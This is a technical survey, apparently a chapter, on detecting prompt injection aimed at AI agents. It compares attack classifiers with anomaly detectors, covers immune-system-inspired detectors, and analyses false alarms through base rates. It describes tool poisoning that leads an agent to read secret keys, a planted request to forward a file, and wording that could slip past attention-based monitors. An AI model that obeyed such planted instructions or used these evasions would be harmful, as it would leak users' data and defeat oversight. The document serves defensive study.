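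An ordinary allowlist gives a yes-or-no verdict, and so does the 1998 monitor if a single unfamiliar sequence is enough to trigger an alarm. With a higher threshold, the monitor tolerates sequences that nearly match one in its table. This can prevent alarms over harmless new sequences, but it can also miss attacks that stay close to normal. An allowlist doesn't accept near matches, so it rejects an address with one wrong letter.

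The software around the detector determines what happens to an unseen item. The 1996 monitor analysed traces after the event and blocked nothing. If the same table were connected to a switch that stops a program at its first unfamiliar sequence, it would enforce refusal by default. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) also describes negative selection, in which the system stores patterns that are absent from normal data and raises an alarm when one appears. Whether a system stores normal patterns or absent ones doesn't determine whether it refuses an item or only reports it.

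### Anomaly detectors and attack classifiers

An anomaly detector can learn from harmless items alone, while an attack classifier also needs examples of attacks. Vendors and researchers often ignore this difference and call any filter for hostile text an anomaly detector.

By this test, the best-known filters for prompt injection are attack classifiers. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2, a small language model, on examples labelled as benign or malicious. PIGuard, first released as InjecGuard, is another small model trained on both kinds. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), PIGuard's developers generated harmless training examples containing words such as "ignore" or "cancel" to stop it from reacting to those words alone. PIGuard is still an attack classifier, although these examples make its errors more sensible.

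Detectors that read a language model's internal state are harder to classify. *PIShield* (2025) describes an attack classifier that uses labelled examples to separate clean prompts from injected ones, based on the model's internal representation of the prompt's last token. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* explains that Attention Tracker looks for attention moving away from the user's instruction. This resembles anomaly detection, but Attention Tracker fails the deletion test because its developers used synthetic attacks to choose which parts of the model to watch. The role probes of Ye and colleagues fit neither category. They learn what system, user and tool messages look like inside the model, and can then detect a tool result that resembles a user's instruction.

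The way a detector's threshold is set doesn't decide its category either. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold from 100 harmless examples, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, although the signal it measures comes from contrasting examples. A hundred examples is also very few for checking a rate that low. Even if a detector flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could easily exceed 1%, since a detector with a true rate of exactly 1% would flag none 37% of the time.

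### Detectors that learn only from harmless inputs

True anomaly detectors for agents do exist, but they are rarer. Many of them convert each item into a list of numbers, x, and measure how far it lies from the average harmless item, μ. A common measure, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses as a baseline, is the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

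The matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where items vary little, just as ten extra files are more unusual for a clerk with steady habits than for one whose habits vary.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two detectors for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One learned from clean runs alone and applied this distance to the model's internal state. The other was a probe that learned from both clean and attacked runs. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

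| Location of the injected text | Learned from clean runs only | Learned from clean and attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible on the screen | 0.546 | 0.998 |
| In the page's underlying structure | 0.539 | 0.705 |
| In a tool's output | 0.740 | 0.771 |

The anomaly detector was close to useless in two of the three places. In tool output it nearly matched the probe, although neither did well. The probe's best score may overstate how well it works, because its developers could not rule out that it responds to any conspicuous block of text. The harmless overlays they used to check this contained less text and read less like instructions. The comparison also covers only one kind of anomaly detector, and one with a better model of normal might perform better.

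*AegisUI* (2026) tries a richer model of normal on structured descriptions of user interfaces, such as forms and buttons. It reduces each description to 18 measurements and trains a small neural network on harmless examples to compress these into 8 numbers and then reconstruct the original 18. The network reconstructs familiar descriptions well, so a large error suggests something unfamiliar. *AegisUI* sets the threshold for flagging at the 95th percentile of errors on harmless training examples, so it flags about one in twenty harmless descriptions, assuming new ones resemble the training examples. Compressing the measurements into 4 numbers instead raised errors on harmless descriptions so much that the threshold became useless.

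*AegisUI* also tests Isolation Forest, a method that flags items in sparsely populated regions of the data. Isolation Forest missed attacks whose measurements fell within the normal range, such as a form with only one or two altered button labels. A button that reads "Cancel" but approves a payment is dangerous because of its meaning, which may barely change the 18 measurements of the form.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) applies the method to harmful text in general, modeling safe prompts and outputs and treating departures as potentially harmful. In a comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups far better than straight-line distance did. This probably doesn't carry over to planted instructions, because toxic text tends to have its own subjects and vocabulary, whereas a planted request to forward a seating plan reads like ordinary office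 mail.

### MindGuard: abnormal influence inside the model

A detector can instead check whether a piece of text has had an abnormal influence on the agent, however ordinary the text looks. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. These descriptions are in the context from the start, so the attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool.

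In their example, a user asks the agent to create a directory. The description of an unrelated tool says that the agent must read a file of secret login keys before creating any directory, and the agent calls a legitimate file-reading tool to do so. MindGuard examines the model's attention scores, which indicate how heavily the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. It discards tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then adds up the squares of the remaining scores between each source and the new tool call. If w is the resulting weight, the score for an unused tool is:

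w(unused tool) / (w(user's request) + w(tool being called))

If the weights are 0.6 for the unused tool, 0.2 for the user's request and 0.3 for the file-reading tool, the score is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, and MindGuard would block the call at a threshold of 0.9. In a normal call, the unused tool might weigh 0.04 against a combined 0.8 for the other two, for a score of 0.05. MindGuard calculates the score separately for the choice of tool and for the values passed to it, because an attacker may change only a value, such as an email's recipient.

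With the model Qwen3-8b and a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard detected 91.2% of 68 poisoned calls. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of 744 normal calls made while a poisoned description was present, and none of 479 calls in clean contexts. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, it caught every poisoned call but wrongly flagged 38.9% of the normal calls made with a poisoned description present and 7.5% of those in clean contexts. The check added less than a second.

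MindGuard works after the text has entered the context and before the tool runs, so it isn't strictly an admission gate. It can identify the tool responsible, which the program could then remove. It also sits on the boundary Axelsson drew. Wang and colleagues note that their definition of an anomaly amounts to a policy, under which only the user's request and a tool's own description may influence a call to that tool. People wrote that rule, and MindGuard uses attention scores only to measure compliance with it. A harmless description, such as "log in with the other tool first", might also break the rule.

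The alarm covers tool descriptions but not the emails and web pages that tools return. Extending it to these would be difficult, because an agent's next step often should depend on what it has just read. If Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the notes should strongly influence the email to Bob. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attention is not strictly a cause of the model's decisions, and that an attacker might find wording that changes a call without attracting much attention. They think this would be hard but offer no proof.

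### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done so much better at tasks such as recommending products and filtering spam. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the difficulty of sound testing, and three premises about what anomaly detectors have to learn. The three premises concern network traffic, so each needs re-examining when the input is text for an agent.

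**The closed-world assumption.** Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal data, so it must assume that anything unlike them is anomalous. This closed-world assumption is safe only if the examples cover everything normal. A spam filter avoids this problem because it learns from both spam and legitimate mail. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning may be better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones.

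The premise applies more strongly to text than to system calls. Sendmail's code is fixed, and nearly all its normal patterns appeared within 3,000 calls, but no sample of emails comes close to covering what people may write next month. The detector that learned only from clean runs scored poorly, which is consistent with this view.

Language models weaken the premise, mostly by making it unnecessary to learn from only one class. A model trained on a wide range of text can already recognize, to some extent, instructions aimed at an AI assistant, and developers can generate thousands of artificial attacks to train on. Detecting injections then resembles spam filtering, a task Sommer and Paxson thought suitable. But this is a reason to build an attack classifier rather than an anomaly detector, and a classifier has a similar problem with attacks unlike its training examples. *PIShield* acknowledges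 that its effectiveness may depend on how varied its training data are.

**The gap between "abnormal" and "attack".** An anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, but an operator needs to know whether it is hostile. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Whether something is hostile depends partly on local policy, which is not in the data. One network's policy may allow traffic that another's forbids.

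The gap between unusual and harmful is at least as wide for text. An anomaly detector could flag a customer's furious but harmless email in capital letters and miss the hostile invitation that asks for the seating plan, because its style is routine. Even detectors trained on attacks have this problem. *PIShield* looks for instruction-like content in data, and its developers expect false alarms on documents that legitimately contain instructions, such as recipes and software manuals.

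Language models help most here. They can identify a sentence as a request to an assistant for a file, which a count of system calls cannot do. There is some evidence that the reading agent itself often notices an injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which the model Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A separate gate could act on that recognition. But even a gate that interprets the invitation correctly lacks the background needed to determine whether the organiser really needs the seating plan.

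Another way to narrow the gap is to measure how content influences the model. In the same comparison of detectors, Attention Tracker, which looks for diverted attention, had an AUC of 0.949 for attacks that succeeded against one Qwen model and 0.691 for attacks that failed. PIShield, which looks for suspicious content, had AUCs of 0.637 and 0.898 respectively. At least on this test, Attention Tracker was therefore better at detecting the attacks that cause harm, while PIShield was better at detecting those the model resisted anyway. The pattern held on a second model, though the prompts marked the boundary between task and outside text more clearly than a real agent's context might.

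Sommer and Paxson observed that even basic features of normal network traffic, such as bandwidth and the mix of applications, vary enormously within hours or seconds. A detector loose enough to accept this variation will miss attacks, while a stricter one will raise constant alarms. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier figures but can hide a brief attack.

Even a single program's behaviour differs between sites. Hofmeyr and colleagues collected normal sequences for the same printing program at MIT and the University of New Mexico. In one comparison, the two tables shared only 141 sequences, 29% of MIT's and 40% of New Mexico's. Text varies far more, and a gate that checks each email as it arrives can't average over a day's emails. Variation in text also affects attack classifiers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that at their default settings, prompt-injection detectors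 raise false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs, which look quite different from the documents in the usual test collections.

A language model can reduce some of this diversity because it represents different wordings of the same request similarly, but it can't reduce the number of different things people legitimately ask for. Attention scores inside the model also vary. Wang and colleagues found that they differed so much between sets of tools that no fixed cutoff worked, so MindGuard uses a ratio.

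The premise is weakest where an agent has a narrow job. If an agent reads only delivery notices from one courier, the model of normal could be quite narrow, since most fields follow a fixed format and a sentence addressed to the agent would stand out. But a developer could then probably write down the format and refuse everything else, without training a detector.

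## Detectors modelled on the immune system

The 1996 system-call monitor stored normal patterns and flagged everything else. In 1994, Stephanie Forrest and other colleagues had tried the reverse, with a detector that stores only patterns absent from normal data. They took the idea from the immune system, which can recognise microbes it has never met and usually leaves the body's own cells alone. Later researchers tested how far the comparison holds for computers, and a 2026 proposal applies it to AI agents.

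### Negative selection in the body

T cells are white blood cells with receptors that bind to particular protein fragments. The body builds these receptors partly at random, so some of them bind to its own proteins. Young T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where they are exposed to most of those proteins, and any cell that binds to one dies. The survivors therefore react almost entirely to foreign proteins. This process, called negative selection, is wasteful, since 95–99% of immature T cells die (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1997, *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*). But the survivors seem to recognise most of an estimated 10¹⁶ possible foreign molecules while tolerating about a million of the body's own.

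### The 1994 algorithm

The computer version comes from Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*. Here "self" is the data to protect, such as a program file that a virus might alter, and "nonself" is anything else. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Cut the protected data into strings of equal length.
2. Generate a random string of that length as a candidate detector.
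3. Compare the candidate with every protected string, and discard it if it matches any of them.
4. Keep it as a detector otherwise, and repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, regularly compare the data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so a match means that something has changed.

Two long strings are almost never identical, so the algorithm uses a looser rule called r-contiguous matching. Two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least r consecutive positions.

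Suppose the protected data are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The candidate 1100 fails because it ends in 00, as 0000 does. The candidate 1101 doesn't match any protected string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus then changes 0000 to 0100, the program reports a change because 0100 and the detector both have 10 in the middle.

### What the detectors cost

Three formulas give the cost. The first is the probability that two random strings match, where l is their length and m is the number of symbols in the alphabet:

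P_M ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

For 32-bit strings and r = 8, this comes to about 0.05 (the exact value is 0.0502). The second formula is the probability that all N_R detectors miss a random change:

P_f ≈ (1 − P_M)^N_R

With 46 detectors, P_f is 0.9498⁴⁶, or 0.094, so the detectors should catch 90.6% of random changes. The third formula gives the number of random candidates needed. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the N_S protected strings, which has probability (1 − P_M)^N_S, so the number of candidates is:

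N_R0 = N_R / (1 − P_M)^N_S

With 128 protected strings, about one candidate in 730 survives, so generating 46 detectors takes about 33,600 candidates. Forrest and colleagues ran 1,000 trials at each of several sizes, replacing one protected string with a random one in each trial. The last row below extends their formula to 256 strings, a size they did not try.

| Protected strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed in trials | Changes caught |
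|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 | 91.5% |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 87.6% |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 84.3% |
| 256 | about 24.5 million | – | – |

Doubling the protected data squares the number of candidates needed to produce each detector, from about 730 to about 532,000. The detection rate also falls below the predicted 90.6%. D'haeseleer and colleagues explain that fewer kinds of candidate survive as the protected set grows, so the detectors overlap more and cover less.

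The number of candidates explodes only if r stays fixed. The 1994 analysis shows that the fewest candidates are needed when P_M is about 1/N_S. For 256 strings, r = 11 comes close to this, and the same formulas give about 1,700 candidates. But each detector would match far fewer strings, so the system would need about 410 detectors instead of 46. D'haeseleer and colleagues also found a way to construct valid detectors directly instead of guessing. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of protected strings, but its time and memory requirements roughly double each time r increases by one.

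Forrest and her colleagues saw a compensating advantage in random detectors, because every computer could have a different set. Four independent sets that each miss half of all changes would together miss about 6%. This helps when several computers check the same data, or when an attack has to succeed on many machines. It helps much less against an attacker who needs only one agent to read one email.

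### Holes

The formulas are also based on random changes, but an attacker can choose what to change. In the small example above, suppose the virus changes 0000 to 1000 instead. The new string begins with 10, like 1011, and its other two neighbouring pairs are both 00, in the same positions as in 0000. Any detector that matched 1000 would share one of these pairs, so it would also match a protected string and the algorithm would have discarded it. D'haeseleer and colleagues use the term "holes" for strings like this, which no valid detector can match.

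Under r-contiguous matching, if two protected strings agree over r − 1 consecutive bits, joining the start of one to the end of the other can produce a hole. D'haeseleer and colleagues showed that holes can also occur under any practical rule in which every detector matches equally many strings. For 250 random 32-bit strings, they counted 2,649 holes among the 4.3 billion possible strings when r = 11. When r = 8, there were 518 million holes, or 12% of all strings, so no number of detectors could have caught 90% of random changes. A system that generated the 24 million candidates for 256 strings would have much the same limit.

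Holes can be useful because they tend to resemble self, and a monitor of program behaviour should probably tolerate small departures from previously observed behaviour. But a virus consists of the same kinds of machine instruction as the program it infects, so its code may fall into a hole. A planted instruction made up of ordinary office phrases may escape detection in a similar way.

### LISYS: detectors on a live network

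In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest applied negative selection to network traffic. Their system, usually known as LISYS, represented each connection as a 49-bit string that encoded the two computers and the service they used, such as file transfer. Self was the set of connections that normally occurred on the network.

Each computer had 100 detectors, which it created at random and replaced over time. The system deleted a new detector if it matched any connection during a trial period. A detector that survived could raise an alarm only after about ten matches within a limited time. A human operator then had a day to confirm the alarm by email. If nobody did, the system treated the alarm as false and deleted the detector. A confirmed detector could become a long-lived "memory" detector that needed only one match.

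The operator confirmed real attacks instead of reporting false alarms, partly because real attacks were rarer and so confirming them took less work. Relying on reports of false alarms would also have let an attacker who could forge them teach the system to tolerate an attack.

Hofmeyr and Forrest tested the system on recorded traffic from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. They used 43 days for training and the next seven to measure false alarms. Without the ten-match threshold or human confirmation, the system raised 74 false alarms a day. The threshold reduced this to 8, and confirmation reduced it to 4, assuming the operator never confirmed a false alarm. This was a low rate for a network with about 26,000 recorded connections a day.

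They also replayed eight incidents, seven real and one artificial. Most of the real ones were probes for weaknesses, and at least one involved a break-in. The system detected seven of the eight, and all eight when each computer rearranged the bits of the connection strings in its own fixed order. This rearrangement, called a permutation mask, gives each computer different holes, so one computer may catch what another can't.

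Two features of the test make the results less encouraging for an agent's gate. The ten-match threshold removed most of the false alarms, but a gate that needed ten similar items to raise an alarm would admit a single hostile email. Hofmeyr and Forrest had also removed about 800,000 of the 2.3 million connections before the test. These came from sources such as web servers and file-transfer servers, which constantly deal with new computers and so have no stable pattern of normal connections.

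### Scaling trouble and Stibor's comparisons

According to Stibor's *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2006), Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley tried a richer description of network traffic because they thought addresses and service numbers alone gave too little information about a connection. Their strings had 33 symbols from an alphabet of ten, with r set to 3 or 4, and they found that generating detectors at random was completely impractical.

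Thomas Stibor began his doctorate hoping to build a working detector from negative selection and ended it convinced that the method was unsuitable. In one calculation, he considered a network of 254 computers that may contact 254 servers on 500 services each, which allows about 32 million normal connections. With LISYS's settings, finding a single valid detector would take about 10⁶⁶⁷⁸¹ random candidates. The number is so large partly because he keeps r at 12. D'haeseleer and colleagues advised choosing r so that 2ʳ is at least the number of protected strings, which here means r = 25. That system would take far less computation to build, but it would need millions of detectors.

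Stibor also compared a newer form of negative selection with standard statistical methods. In the newer form, each item is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and each detector is a sphere that contains no normal points. A new item that falls inside a sphere counts as an anomaly. He used KDD Cup 1999, a collection of labelled network connections with 41 measurements each, and drew 20 random samples of 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks. Every method learned only from the normal connections.

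| Method | Attacks detected | Normal connections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Negative selection, best setting | 2.66% | 0% |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the normal points | 99.78% | 0.05% |
| Parzen windows, which estimate how densely normal points surround a new one | 99.93% | 0% |
| Storing every normal point and flagging anything not close to one | 100% | 0% |

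The last column is a poor guide to false alarms in use, because Stibor measured them on the same normal connections the methods had learned from. A method that stores every normal point can't flag any of those points, and with a small enough radius it will flag almost everything else. Negative selection's low detection rate is still a real failure. The algorithm typically placed one or two large spheres, estimated that they covered 99% of the space, and stopped. In 41 dimensions, most of the space lies in the corners, and the spheres missed nearly all of it.

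Negative selection generally beat the statistical methods on two small data sets, one of iris flowers and one of blood tests, with only four measurements per item. Its weakness is therefore with complex data. Text is complex, and the detectors described earlier often represent it with far more than 41 numbers.

Stibor's more basic objection was that it makes little sense to describe everything abnormal when one can describe the normal data directly. The normal region is usually much smaller. However, Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) point out in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* that the choice affects which errors an incomplete detector makes. A system that stores abnormal patterns overlooks attacks if some patterns are missing, while one that stores normal patterns raises false alarms.

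Stibor also disputed the value of permutation masks. In his view, a detector needs holes close to the normal data, because they let it accept harmless items it has not seen before. In his experiments, rearranging the bits scattered the holes across the whole space and sometimes increased their number. LISYS did find one more incident with the masks, but that is one case out of eight, and Stibor's tests used artificial data instead of network traffic.

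### Elberfeld and Textor's reply

Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor later answered the complaint about computation, at least for strings. They showed that a program can classify strings exactly as a full set of detectors would, without generating any detectors. The program builds a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. The time to build the automaton grows in proportion to the number of protected strings, not exponentially with r. Checking a new string takes time proportional to its length.

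This removes the exponential complexity that Stibor identified in all earlier methods for strings. The verdicts are no better, because the automaton has the same holes and raises the same false alarms as the full set of detectors it replaces. It also doesn't settle what the strings should describe, which was Kim and Bentley's other complaint, or help with spherical detectors.

It also leaves less reason to use negative selection at all. The simplest kind of detector looks for one fragment of r symbols in one position. A full set of these detectors flags any string with a fragment that never occurs in that position in the normal data. A program can flag the same strings by storing the normal fragments instead, much as the 1996 monitor stored normal pairs of system calls.

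### Danger theory

Other researchers thought the problem lay in the biological theory behind the detectors. The immunologist Polly Matzinger had argued that the immune system responds to signs of damage, not to foreignness itself. Aickelin and Cayzer list some of her evidence. The body doesn't attack food or gut bacteria, although both are foreign. It does attack some tumours, which are its own cells. The body's own proteins also change over a lifetime, so a distinction between own and foreign learned early would go out of date.

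In danger theory, a cell that dies unnaturally sends out an alarm. Nearby immune cells collect protein fragments from the area and present them to lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells. A lymphocyte becomes active if it recognises a fragment and receives a danger signal. If it recognises a fragment without receiving a danger signal, it dies, which removes cells that react to harmless material.

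Aickelin and Cayzer suggested several danger signals for computers, including unusual memory use, inappropriate disk activity, programs that end abnormally and unexpected changes to files. They used the theory as a source of engineering ideas, without defending it as biology. They acknowledged that the exact danger signal in the body was unclear, and that some damage, such as a surgical cut, should not provoke an immune attack.

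Danger theory suits an agent in one respect, because an agent has to accept foreign text as the body accepts food. But a danger signal appears only after some harm has begun. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, identified the difficulty before anyone applied the theory to computers. The immune system exists to keep the body alive and has no need to keep secrets. A body can recover from losing some cells, but a company can't make a file secret again once its agent has emailed it to a stranger.

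### The dendritic cell algorithm

The dendritic cell algorithm applies danger theory. It is modelled on immune cells that collect protein fragments and sense whether the surrounding tissue is healthy. Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin (2010), in *The DCA*, tested the algorithm on port scans, in which someone probes many computers to find out which services they run. Such scans often precede an attack.

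The algorithm receives two streams of data. One consists of suspects, in this case the identity number of whichever program has just made a system call. The other consists of signals about the state of the computer, which a person has sorted into types beforehand:

- P, a strong sign of an attack, such as a burst of network error messages.
- D, a possible sign of danger, such as a high rate of outgoing traffic.
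- S, a sign of safety, such as a steady rate of traffic.

A fourth type, inflammation, amplifies the others. Each of about 100 artificial cells collects suspects and signals until its total exposure passes a random limit. It then compares two sums built up over that time, with these weights in the experiment:

danger score = 8P + 4D − 12S

safety score = S

Suppose a cell takes one reading, with P at 40, D at 50 and S at 20. The danger score is 320 + 200 − 240 = 280 and the safety score is 20, so the cell labels everything it collected as dangerous. If S were 60, the danger score would be −200 and the cell would label the same suspects as safe. A program's final score is the share of its appearances that cells labelled dangerous. Many cells sample each program at different times, so one cell's mistake has little effect.

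In the main test, a user scanned 254 network addresses from the monitored computer while browsing the web with Firefox. Greensmith and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on the 7,000-second recording of this session. Every program scored low before the scan began, but the scores of both the scanning program and Firefox rose during it. Over the whole recording, the scanner averaged 0.07 and Firefox 0.03. When Greensmith and colleagues calculated scores over short stretches of 100 appearances, both programs scored high while the scan was running.

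Firefox scored high because it was active when the danger signals appeared. An agent's gate could make the same mistake if it flagged whatever text had arrived just before something went wrong. If the agent had read a client's email and a hostile web page within a few seconds of each other, timing alone could not show which one caused the problem.

Greensmith and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a self-organizing map, an established kind of neural network that groups similar data. The two performed about equally well and raised false alarms for the same programs. The map had learned from ten sessions of normal use, whereas the dendritic cell algorithm needed no training. But people had chosen the algorithm's signals after studying how port scans affect a computer, and had picked the P signals because they indicate a scan. The result therefore gives little idea of how well the algorithm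 would detect an attack that nobody had studied.

### The Agent-Native Immune System

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, apply these ideas to AI agents. They argue that filters at the boundary can't inspect an agent's reasoning or check where its memories came from, so some of the defence should operate inside the agent. Their design has six layers, from secure hardware at the bottom to a network through which agents share defences at the top. The layer closest to an admission gate, called barrier immunity, cleans and isolates inputs before the model reasons about them.

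Shen and colleagues call an attack a virus and a defence against it a vaccine. A vaccine may be a rule, such as a list of permitted tools, or a small adjustment to the model itself. When the system detects something suspicious, it generates candidate vaccines and tests them in a "thymus simulator" against a collection of benign agent behaviours. The share of these behaviours that a candidate blocks is its autoimmunity rate, or false-positive rate. The system rejects any candidate whose rate is above a set limit, which Shen and colleagues say should typically be between 0.01 and 0.05. A gate that blocked harmless items at a rate of 0.01 would still stop about 100 a day in the office example.

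Despite the vaccine terminology, the simulator resembles negative selection because it discards candidate defences that react to self. However, its candidates respond to a suspected attack instead of being random, and a candidate can pass even if it blocks a few benign behaviours. Responding to suspected attacks avoids the need to cover everything abnormal, which caused much trouble for earlier systems, but the system must detect an attack before it can prepare a vaccine.

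Shen and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual framework and report no measured autoimmunity rate. They say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on that rate, on how quickly vaccines respond or on how long attackers take to evade them. They acknowledge that constant monitoring may make an agent too slow for some uses. The proposal offers a sensible rule for testing new defences, but no evidence yet that the defences work.

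The rate would also depend on which behaviours the simulator treats as benign. Shen and colleagues want the collection of benign behaviours to grow with the agent's history. If a hijacked action got into the collection unnoticed, the simulator would count any vaccine that blocked that action as harming the agent, and might reject it. LISYS carried the same risk, because it would delete a detector that matched a hostile connection during the detector's trial period. Hofmeyr and Forrest accepted this because hostile connections were rare and other detectors were likely to catch them.

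### What could "self" mean for an agent?

Self is clear for a file that should never change, and for most office computers, which contact the same few machines every day. An agent that reads email and web pages has almost no self, if self means familiar text, because it has to deal with strangers, like the web servers that Hofmeyr and Forrest had to leave out.

Self could instead mean the agent's usual behaviour. Somayaji and colleagues recommended this for computer programs, proposing to identify each program by what it does. As with incoming text, this works best for an agent with a narrow job, such as recording courier deliveries, where emailing a file would stand out. An office assistant forwards files every day, so forwarding the seating plan would look normal. This check also happens after the text has entered the context, so it limits what the agent does rather than what it reads.

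A third possibility is to define self by what the user has asked for. In the calendar example, all the text in the outsider's invitation is foreign. The agent needs the time and the room to summarise the meeting, but the user never asked it to forward the seating plan. This boundary depends on who may give the agent instructions, which a detector can't learn from a sample of normal invitations. Enforcing it would require provenance labels and a rule about whose instructions count.

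## The base-rate problem

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless items, nearly all its alarms will be false when attacks are rare enough, because that 1% can far outnumber the attacks. Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 1999, and it also applies to a gate that flags emails and web pages on their way to an agent.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Precision is the share of flagged items that are hostile. Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Out of N items, πN are hostile, and the gate flags a share D of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the gate flags a share F of those. Therefore:

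precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to the probability that an item is hostile, given that the gate has flagged it. Dividing the hostile flagged items by the harmless ones gives a version that is easier to use:

odds that a flagged item is hostile = π/(1 − π) × D/F

The first fraction is the odds before the check, and D/F is the factor by which an alarm raises them.

Axelsson illustrates the theorem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99, from 1:9,999 to 99:9,999, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

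### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users that logs a million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

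The first row comes from 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), which is almost exactly two thirds. The last row is easier to picture with the records grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site then gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

Missing 30% of the attacks lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in the false-positive rate makes the alarms almost useless. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detection system more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

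How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson noted that nobody had tested this experimentally for intrusion detection. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Security specialists have long advised intruders to tackle an alarm system during working hours, because staff used to false alarms are likely to be lax if it goes off.

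Axelsson also compared published test results with the required rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors in one group of tests. A few others came close, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

### The office agent's alarms

The office agent in the running example receives 10,000 items a day, one of them hostile. Suppose its gate catches 82% of hostile items at a false-positive rate of 1%, as the best of fifteen detectors did on one agent benchmark in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Its precision is:

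0.0001 × 0.82 / (0.0001 × 0.82 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.8%

The gate raises about 100 false alarms a day and 0.82 real ones. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, if the detection rate can be kept at 82%:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 89% |

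For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 12,000. If a detector flags none of n harmless items, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming the 1-in-12,000 rate would take about 36,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Replaying the correct tool calls for all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the 82% figure, produces only 339 harmless items.

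An item that the gate admits is very likely to be safe, but 99.99% of items were already harmless before screening. The gate lets through about 0.18 hostile items a day among 9,899 harmless ones, which reduces the hostile share from one in 10,000 to about one in 55,000.

### Precision of agent detectors

Published test scores rarely reveal this problem because test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that examine records of what agents did. In test sets with both normal and anomalous records, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the records. None of the evaluations varied that share to test how the detectors perform when attacks are rare.

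They then tested their own detectors, which score an agent's whole session after it ends and send alerts to an analyst. One was a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent called and how it behaved, not on any text. It caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. About half the sessions in the test set were attacked, so roughly 80% of its alerts were right. If 2% of sessions were attacked, 7.6% of its alerts would be right, with about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the running example's rate per task, 0.4% would be right.

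The model's AUC was 0.879 at every attack rate, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. A second model, which read the sequence of tool calls, had a higher AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at a 2% attack rate, but it caught only 68.2% of attacks.

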